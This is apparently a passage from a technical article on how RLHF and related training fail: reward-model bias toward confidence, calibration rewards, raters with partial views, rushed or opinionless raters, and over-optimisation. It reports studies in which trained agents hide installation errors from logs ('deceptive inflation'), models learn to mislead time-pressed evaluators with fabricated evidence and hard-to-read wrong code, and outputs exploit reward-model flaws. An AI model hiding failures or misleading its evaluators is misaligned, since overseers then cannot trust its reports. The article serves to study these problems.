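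The researchers' own error rates are rough, because they checked about 60 answers for each instruction and describe their judgements as not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why the researchers found fewer errors in them. But that can't explain why the crowd workers found more errors in them.

This is evidence of label bias, because the crowd workers were asked only about factual errors and so weren't trading accuracy against other qualities.

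Other crowd workers rated the overall quality of the answers, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Training on such ratings could make a model more assertive, though good answers may just sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

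### Reward models that prefer high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested two open models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, before and after preference training. The models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before preference training they used much of the scale, but afterward they gave mostly high ratings.

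To find out why, the researchers made two copies of the same answer and added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the dataset marked the answer as the worse of its pair. ArmoRM, one of these models, showed the bias even though it scores several qualities separately.

Preference datasets rarely contain stated confidence, so the reward models probably didn't learn to favor it directly from raters. They may have extrapolated from raters' preference for assertive wording. The bias would then be an estimation error whose direction came from the labels. Leng and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same pairs, so they couldn't measure how much the raters' preference and the estimation error each contributed.

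They tested two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model on extra pairs, in which high confidence wins if raters had chosen the answer and low confidence wins if they had rejected it. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer and then adjusts the score:

reward = r + 2 · (r − r_avg) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the bare answer, r_avg is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At 90% confidence, an answer one point above the average gains 0.8 points, and one that is one point below loses 0.8.

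The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 20.8 | 46.1 | 86.1 |
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3 | 42.5 | 88.4 |
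| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 22.2 | 54.8 | 89.5 |
| The same prompts with the corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 12.1 | 39.9 | 83.9 |
| PPO with the adjusted score (PPO-C) | 4.6 | 34.9 | 80.3 |

The third and fourth rows isolate the reward model's effect because they use the same prompts. When the policy gave confidence scores during training and the reward model favoured high ones, the policy learned to give near-certain scores almost every time. Correcting the reward model cut the calibration error on CommonsenseQA by almost half, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. The corrected model still used the Bradley-Terry loss, so the loss hadn't forced the bias.

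The evidence that ordinary PPO worsens calibration is weaker. Leng and colleagues say it does, but for Llama3-8B without reasoning, calibration error fell on four of the six datasets. Accuracy rose on those four, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy if confidence stays the same. For Mistral-7B, calibration error rose slightly on most datasets.

Neither correction rewards a model for stating 70% confidence when its answer has a 70% chance of being right. The PPO-C adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so the reward is highest at 100% confidence for an answer with an above-average expected score, and at 0% for one with a below-average expected score.

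### Confidence before preference training

The GSM8K column also shows severe overconfidence before preference training. Llama3-8B then got 12% of the problems right with a calibration error of 86 points, so its average stated confidence must have been close to 98%. The model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the overconfidence could have come from there or from pretraining.

False statements can begin in pretraining, before RLHF. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that learning to predict text produces errors even when every sentence in the training data is true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the theorem implies that the base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model's probabilities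 for each date can be well calibrated, but when it writes an answer it has to pick one date, and it may state a guess as plainly as a fact.

Reinforcement learning can distort the probabilities a model gives to its answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched how often such options were right, and afterwards the match was worse.

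Optimisation could make a model overconfident even with a perfect reward. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, matching how often each is right. If a right answer earns 1 point, A earns 0.2 more on average. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, and chooses it 92% of the time. This gets more answers right, but the model's 92% probability for A now overstates A's 60% chance of being right.

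Preference training can also reduce false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) lists RLHF among the effective remedies for confident falsehoods.

### Why a reward for correctness ignores doubt

The substitution test can go further here than for the other faults, because developers can remove human preferences altogether. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, developers can give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, without using raters or the Bradley-Terry formula. If models still become overconfident, then a wrong model of human preferences isn't necessary to cause overconfidence.

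Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. For example, if a correct answer earns one point and a model has a 20% chance of guessing it, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

This reward also gives the model no reason to state its doubts. A wrong answer gets no reward whether the model says it is 20% or 99% sure, so training does not directly correct a model that starts out overconfident. Training may even raise stated confidence, if right answers tend to come with confident statements and both are reinforced together. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness made calibration worse.

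### What the Brier score changes

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes subtracting a penalty based on the Brier score, a measure devised for weather forecasts. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

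p · [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) · c² = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is smallest when c = p, so the model scores highest when its stated confidence matches its true chance of being right. The first term rises with p, so finding a better answer still raises the score. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.04 points on average with a stated confidence of 20%, but −0.45 with a stated confidence of 90%.

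The correctness point is essential because without it, a model can get full marks by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The average reward without that point is −p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which reaches its maximum of zero when c = p and p is either 0 or 1.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards on three small models, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4. The table shows Qwen 2.5's accuracy on questions about a set of documents from which the researchers had removed two at random.

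| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model stopped giving right answers. Doubling the penalty made it give up on many of the harder questions, and some of its answers were just "Unknown". With the doubled penalty, the best average reward for trying a question is p(2p − 1), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by answering wrongly with zero confidence.

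The model trained on correctness alone was the most overconfident, while the one trained with the single Brier penalty was well calibrated and about as accurate. The other models and datasets mostly followed the same pattern, except for Qwen 3 on one set of math problems, where badly formatted answers lowered its accuracy. On the same problems, Qwen 2.5 lost about two points of accuracy with the Brier penalty.

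Only the reward changed, so it must have caused the differences in calibration. The experiment shows that models can be overconfident after training that uses no human preferences. It can't show how much of the overconfidence in an RLHF-trained assistant has this cause.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overstated confidence more than understated confidence, which could suit uses where a confident mistake does more harm than needless doubt.

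### Giving credit for "I don't know"

The Brier reward teaches a model to state its confidence in a guess accurately, but not to withhold the guess. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that teaches a model to withhold guesses when its confidence is too low. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold given in the question. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average. A wrong answer loses 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9.

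Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who optimise for these scores will keep producing models that guess, but they don't measure how strongly benchmarks influence training.

Training experiments show that models respond to credit for admitting ignorance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for saying "I don't know" to training that rewarded correct answers. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

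*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave a full point for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. The model mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. The reward alone can't explain why it didn't abstain on every question, because abstaining always earned at least as much as answering. Something else, perhaps a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, must have kept it answering some of them.

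### What a single score could explain

Overall ratings can encourage guessing, as right-or-wrong grading does. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 answers and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

Suppose raters deduct 1 point for a refusal and 0.5 points for a factual error they notice. If they notice a fifth of the errors, a wrong answer loses 0.1 points on average. If they also treat "I don't know" as a refusal, a model scores better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong than by saying it doesn't know. The deductions are invented, but the example shows how combining several qualities into one score could reward bluffing.

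Scoring accuracy separately would let designers give it more weight, but it wouldn't reveal the errors that raters miss. In the experiment on tone, the crowd workers judged accuracy separately, and assertive wording still misled them. Better checking might help more, since crowd workers who had looked for specific errors gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely. This required no change to the preference model.

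A single score can also leave out how much a mistake matters. Someone playing a quiz may want a guess that would be dangerous for someone choosing a dose of medicine. Kalai and colleagues point out that if nobody states how confident a model must be before it answers, no model is best for every such threshold unless it is always right. The reward model could in principle avoid this problem if it were given the omitted context, which here is the stakes. None of these studies tested that with human comparisons.

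But a single-number reward doesn't have to cause overconfidence. Correctness minus the Brier penalty is a single number, and it produced well-calibrated models because it depends on the model's stated confidence, which a reward for correctness alone leaves out. A reward can also cause overconfidence less directly, as one penalty on length did.

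## Failures that a better preference model would leave in place

A preference model that predicts every choice correctly also predicts the mistaken ones, so training would still favour a wrong answer that most raters prefer.

To correct such mistakes, designers need information that the raters' choices don't contain, such as an answer key or an account of how the mistakes arise. A better preference model could include such an account. For instance, if designers know that raters saw only half of a system's work, they can allow for that when interpreting the raters' choices. This can correct some of the mistakes, but it requires much more than a more flexible formula.

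Other failures would remain even if every choice were right. The comparisons may fit more than one set of scores, or the policy may be unable to represent the best behaviour. Strong optimisation also exploits any errors left in the reward.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A language model that runs software commands does much of its work out of the user's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who compares two runs of such a system from their logs:

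P(o beats o′) = σ(k · (V(o) − V(o′))), with V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

Here o is the log the rater sees, s is a sequence of events that could have produced it, and G(s) is the true value of those events. B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to s after reading the log, and k measures how reliably the rater picks the run that looks better. V(o) is therefore the run's apparent value.

The choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with apparent value in place of true value, so they contain no cycles and a Bradley-Terry model can fit them exactly. If each course of events always produces the same log, ordinary RLHF learns the apparent value and therefore trains the policy to make its work look good.

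In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install CUDA, a software package for Nvidia graphics cards. It can install the package normally, install it with a setting that hides error messages, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. When the log shows nothing, the rater assigns a 25% chance to a hidden failure and so values the log at −1.5.

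| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.25 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.5 |

Hiding errors looks best to the rater, although installing normally is better. It stops looking best only if the rater thinks a silent log is more than two-thirds likely to conceal a failure. Lang and colleagues ran simulations with their own values, and the agent changed its behaviour exactly where they had calculated it would.

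A rater who knew that the agent always hid its errors would treat every log that showed no errors as a failure, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding them. Lang and colleagues show more generally that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's policy would judge it correctly on average, but they call this case unrealistic.

Suspicious raters can cause a different problem by teaching the agent to show detail the user doesn't want. In a second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a mathematics package, whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can turn on a detailed log, which the user would rather not read. The installation always works and is worth 6, or 4 with the detailed log. A rater who thinks there is only a 50% chance that a silent log means success values it at 3, so the agent learns to produce the detailed log, losing 2 points of value.

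Making the rater more trusting doesn't solve this, because if the rater assumes that silence means success, an agent that skips the installation looks as good as one that completes it. If installations sometimes fail with a visible error, skipping the installation looks better than attempting it.

Lang and colleagues call hiding errors "deceptive inflation", because it increases the amount by which the rater overestimates the agent. They call the needless log "overjustification", because it reduces the rater's underestimate at a cost in true value. They prove that if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one under these conditions, the worse policy must show at least one of the two. The reason is that

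apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If a policy looks better than the best policy but is worth less, the difference between how good it looks and what it is worth must be larger than it is for the best policy. That difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the policy must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than the best policy. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same choices.

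Designers who knew what the raters saw and believed could infer true values from apparent ones. Lang and colleagues tried this on two versions of each example, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they had specified. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases, and the corrected method found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the rater's choices in that case didn't determine the true values.

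The remaining case failed for a similar reason. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so we can't infer separate values for these two outcomes from the rater's choices. A reward function that strongly favours switching them off fits those choices as well as the correct one.

The corrected method predicts the same choices as ordinary RLHF and differs only in what it infers from them. It also requires knowing the raters' beliefs, which would be hard to obtain for real people. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward if the choices determine the true values. But Lang and colleagues show that when the choices leave the true values ambiguous, a reward consistent with every choice can lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

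### Raters who run out of time

Raters may not have time to check the evidence, even when they have all of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have an answer key, so the researchers could check people's verdicts against it.

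They used PPO to train models with about 7 billion parameters, using three rewards. For the questions, one reward model imitated people's evaluations of such arguments, and another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

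The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
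|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests for its problem. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluators' first test.

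Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, not PPO, was the cause. The reward for programs used no preference model, so Bradley-Terry can't have caused the result for programs.

However, the training setup is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they say made the setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. Their post *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes this counter-evidence as "not comprehensive". If they are right, the figures still show that people can misjudge a model trained on a faulty reward, but they don't show that ordinary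 RLHF produces such models.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The comparison doesn't separate the effect of evaluators' mistakes from the effect of fitting the reward, so it supports the general concern but doesn't show the cause.

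A preference model could give less weight to hurried choices if some raters took longer than others and the data recorded each rater's time, but it can't recover a judgement that no rater had time to make.

### Answers from people with no opinion

A rater may also choose without having a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they hold no view, and may answer differently when someone asks again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF data contain many answers of this kind. They place responses on a scale according to how much each says about the rater's values:

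- A non-attitude says nothing, because the rater has no preference and answers only to complete the task.
- A constructed preference says something, but the rater forms it on the spot from whatever seems important at the time.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under different wordings.

They also allow for measurement artefacts, such as a score from someone who misread the task.

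To look for these responses, they used two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found pairs of ratings that the same person had given to the same or similar material, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of them as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. All 44 pairs were already inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes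 are in the whole dataset.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistency was not evenly balanced noise. With small samples of raters, removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift caused by filtering, but the analysis measures the gap between the two groups. If the groups are equally large and rated similar prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. The link between consistency and severity may also come partly from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

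Inconsistent answers can still express a real preference. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a model can treat this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable for constructed preferences. The rater who scored the greeting three ways might have been comparing it with other answers on the screen, and a model that included those answers could then explain the scores.

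A richer preference model could also filter out some non-attitudes. Suppose that 30% of raters have no opinion and choose at random, while the others choose A 90% of the time. A then wins 78% of the pooled comparisons, so its lead is 1.27 points instead of 2.20. A Bradley-Terry model with a separate consistency parameter for each rater could recover the 2.20 if each rater judged enough pairs.

Random answers shrink the preferred answer's lead but don't reverse it, whereas habits can reverse it. Suppose that 60% of raters have no opinion and pick the longer answer 70% of the time, while the other 40% choose the shorter answer 55% of the time. The longer answer wins 60% of comparisons, even though the raters with an opinion favour the shorter one. If the habit were to pick the answer on the left, developers could randomise the positions and estimate its effect, as Arena did. A steady habit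 of picking longer answers looks the same in the data as a taste for them, and asking raters the same question twice wouldn't expose it.

Both datasets record scores rather than choices between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing answers can be easier than scoring them, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Preferences are likely to be least stable on questions about values, where the right answer is also hardest to check.

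### Too few comparisons to fix the scores

Correct labels from a perfectly consistent rater can still produce a bad reward model. A comparison constrains the difference between two answers' scores. If an answer never appears in the data, its score depends on how the network generalises, and networks that fit the same comparisons may generalise differently.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, demonstrated this with eight prompts and eight possible answers, one of which was right for each prompt. An ideal annotator compared the right answer with two randomly chosen wrong ones, so at least five of the seven wrong answers to each prompt never appeared in a comparison for that prompt. The reward model's scores were far from ideal, and the policy that PPO trained on them was also far from the best.

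The researchers then trained three more reward models from different random starting points. They optimised a weighted sum of the original objective (40%) and the worst result under the additional models (60%). This recovered the best policy without changing the annotator, the comparisons or the Bradley-Terry loss. It may have worked because the reward models agreed where they had data and made different mistakes elsewhere, so few wrong answers scored well with all of them.

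A better preference model could make better use of the existing comparisons, for example by separating differences between raters from differences between answers, but it wouldn't supply the missing ones.

### Policies that can't represent the best answer

DPO has a further weakness because its policy also serves as its reward model. It implicitly scores an answer as β log(π / π_ref), so it can only learn scores that some setting of the policy's parameters can produce. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limit can make training harmful even with unlimited comparisons from raters who follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

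Their smallest example has three answers, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and writes the answers in the proportions

a : b : c = e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1

The reference policy has θ = 0 and produces each answer a third of the time. Any change that makes *a* more likely than *c* must make *b* less likely than *c*, so the policy can't make both good answers more likely than the bad one.

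Suppose nearly all comparisons are between a and c, and raters prefer a by a score difference of 1. DPO matches this by setting βθ = 1, which also gives b an implied score one point below c's, when it should be two points above. The few comparisons that involve b have too little weight to prevent this. If nearly all comparisons are between a and b instead, DPO makes θ negative and b becomes more common. The table gives the results for β = 1, along with the best policy that ordinary RLHF could reach using the same single parameter and an accurate reward model.

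| | a | b | c | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, comparing mostly a and c | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, comparing mostly a and b | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

With the first set of comparisons, DPO makes the best answer the rarest and leaves the policy worse than before training. A separate reward model avoids this because it can give each answer its own score. With unlimited data that includes every pair, the imbalance between pairs doesn't affect its scores.

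The Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly here, and the policy would still have only one parameter if the formula were replaced. Real language models have billions of parameters but vastly more possible answers, so they can't adjust each answer's probability independently. It is less clear how much this limitation matters in practice.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but adds an adjustable score to each training answer. A penalty discourages scores that would change which policy RLHF selects. After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 39% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 27% after DPO. The improvement is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the extra scores may help training in other ways.

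A lopsided reference policy can also leave the trained policy preferring the answer that raters rejected, as it can with minority preferences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that DPO's loss can fall while this preference remains, so a developer who watches only the loss could miss the problem. They conclude that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives. But they also accept that the best RLHF policy would prefer the rejected answer, so the KL penalty is enough to explain the failure.

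### Why optimisation finds the errors

A policy's learned reward can keep rising after its real quality has stopped improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It happens because choosing the answer with the highest estimated quality also favours answers whose estimates are too high.

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over all answers, the errors cancel out. But when best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, the winner scores 3.55 on average, half from quality and half from error. Its average quality is therefore 1.77, while choosing by true quality would give 2.51.

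Quality still improves with more samples in this example, though only half as fast as the score. Quality falls only if the reward model makes very large errors on a few answers. Suppose the reward model scores ordinary answers perfectly, but one answer in 1,000 gets a score of 10 because of a flaw, when its true quality is −5. The true quality of ordinary answers follows the same bell curve as before.

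| Answers sampled | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | −5.00 |

This reward model ranks 99.8% of randomly drawn pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem. Sampling more answers improves the results at first, then makes them much worse.

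Neither calculation uses the Bradley-Terry formula. A general pairwise model estimates how often an answer would beat its rivals, and optimisation will favour answers for which that estimate is too high. Its predictions can't exceed 100%, but this limit doesn't prevent the problem, because the model can still predict that a flawed answer will win more often than the others. The same applies to a language model that grades answers directly.

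Even highly rated reward models make errors that optimisation can find. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used optimisation to produce gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers, although random strings of tokens scored poorly. They also cite Gao and colleagues (2023), who measured how true quality declines as RLHF moves a policy away from its starting point.

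A better preference model would remove errors caused by a wrong formula or missing context, but not those caused by limited data or mistaken labels. Developers could then optimise somewhat harder before quality fell. A stronger KL penalty (larger β) or fewer samples in best-of-N (smaller N) reduces the damage from all of these errors, but also gives up some real improvement.

Yan and colleagues' worst-case method works against errors that differ between reward models, since an answer one model overrates by chance will usually score lower with another. It can't help with errors the models share, such as those they would all learn from raters who missed the same bug. Removing the reward model wouldn't help with those either. A programmer who tests 1,000 drafts with the same two simple checks is more likely to find one that passes both but is still wrong than one who tests ten.

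## Experiments with simulated annotators whose preferences are known

Human raters reveal their choices but not the preferences behind them, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some choices reflect no preference at all. With simulated raters, the researcher sets the preferences in advance by picking a rule that gives every answer a true value. The researcher then labels pairs of answers with this rule, runs RLHF on the labels, and scores the trained policy's answers with the same rule.

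With simulated annotators, a researcher can change one possible cause of failure at a time. The annotators can follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly or break it in a known way. Simulated labels are easy to generate, so the researcher can add comparisons until little estimation error remains. Because the preferences are known, the researcher can also compare the learned reward with the true value at every stage of optimisation.

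### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the rater. They called it the gold reward model and always labelled the answer it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels, then optimised against the smaller models using best-of-N or PPO.

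The gold score first rose and later fell. The researchers described its gain in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own fitted values of a and b. Gao and colleagues call these coefficients α and β, but their β is not the KL weight. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), so halving b doubles the best achievable gain. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b · d.

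The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

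The gold model gives each answer one score, so its choices contain no cycles and don't depend on hidden context. They depart from Bradley-Terry only in the link function, because Bradley-Terry predicts a near-even split when two scores are close, while the gold model never picks the lower-scoring answer. The labels also match the true values by definition. Errors in fitting the reward model and strong optimisation are therefore enough to cause over-optimisation, even without biased raters or preferences that a single score can't rank.

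Because independent, well-behaved noise would only slow the rise in the gold score, Gao and colleagues attribute the score's fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, on which the reward model's predictions become unreliable. If so, collecting new comparisons should help. They calculate that covering the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model in each, would add b · d · log k to the gain, but they didn't test this.

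Changing the KL penalty affected how far the policy moved but not its gold score at a given distance, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A similar curve describes methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements instead of a gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Smaller models and those with a tighter KL limit relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

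### How far exact Bradley-Terry choices can take a policy

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested raters who always choose the better answer and raters who choose with exact Bradley-Terry probabilities. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to as many as 300,000 comparisons.

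They also proved a limit on the gain in true reward, for a simplified setting in which the rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. A policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among them, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies at most s · √(2 log n) above the average.

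The limit applies however the policy uses the comparisons, so a better preference model wouldn't help the policy exceed it. The limit also rises slowly as comparisons are added. If p = 1 and K is large, going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 16%. Real reward models can generalise from one answer to similar ones, which the proof assumes they can't do. Even so, gains proportional to the square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in the experiments.

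Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should raise K, the limit on optimisation, in proportion to log(pM). A tighter limit leaves information in the comparisons unused, while a looser one risks over-optimisation. The right strength of optimisation therefore depends on the amount of data, even when the preference model is exactly right.

### Adding disagreement and random errors

Human raters are less consistent than a gold model. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce this inconsistency with 13 simulated raters, made by giving several OpenAI language models different prompts and examples. They also reversed 25% of the labels at random during training. They compared training on these labels with training on human choices and on the choices of GPT-4 with a single prompt.

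With human feedback, win rates rose and then fell as the learned reward increased. The same happened with the 13 noisy simulated raters, but not with the single GPT-4 rater. In the single-rater simulation, best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, although PPO did better with human feedback.

The single GPT-4 rater matched people's majority choices 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but it was too consistent. Among people, one choice disagreed with the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 43% among the noisy simulated raters and 10% for GPT-4.

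Reversed labels weaken the preferences in the data without changing their direction, as do random answers from raters with no opinion. Reversing a quarter of the labels moves every preference halfway towards 50%, so it takes about four times as many comparisons to measure a slight preference as accurately. This supports Dubois and colleagues' hypothesis that variable labels cause over-optimisation by making the reward model worse.

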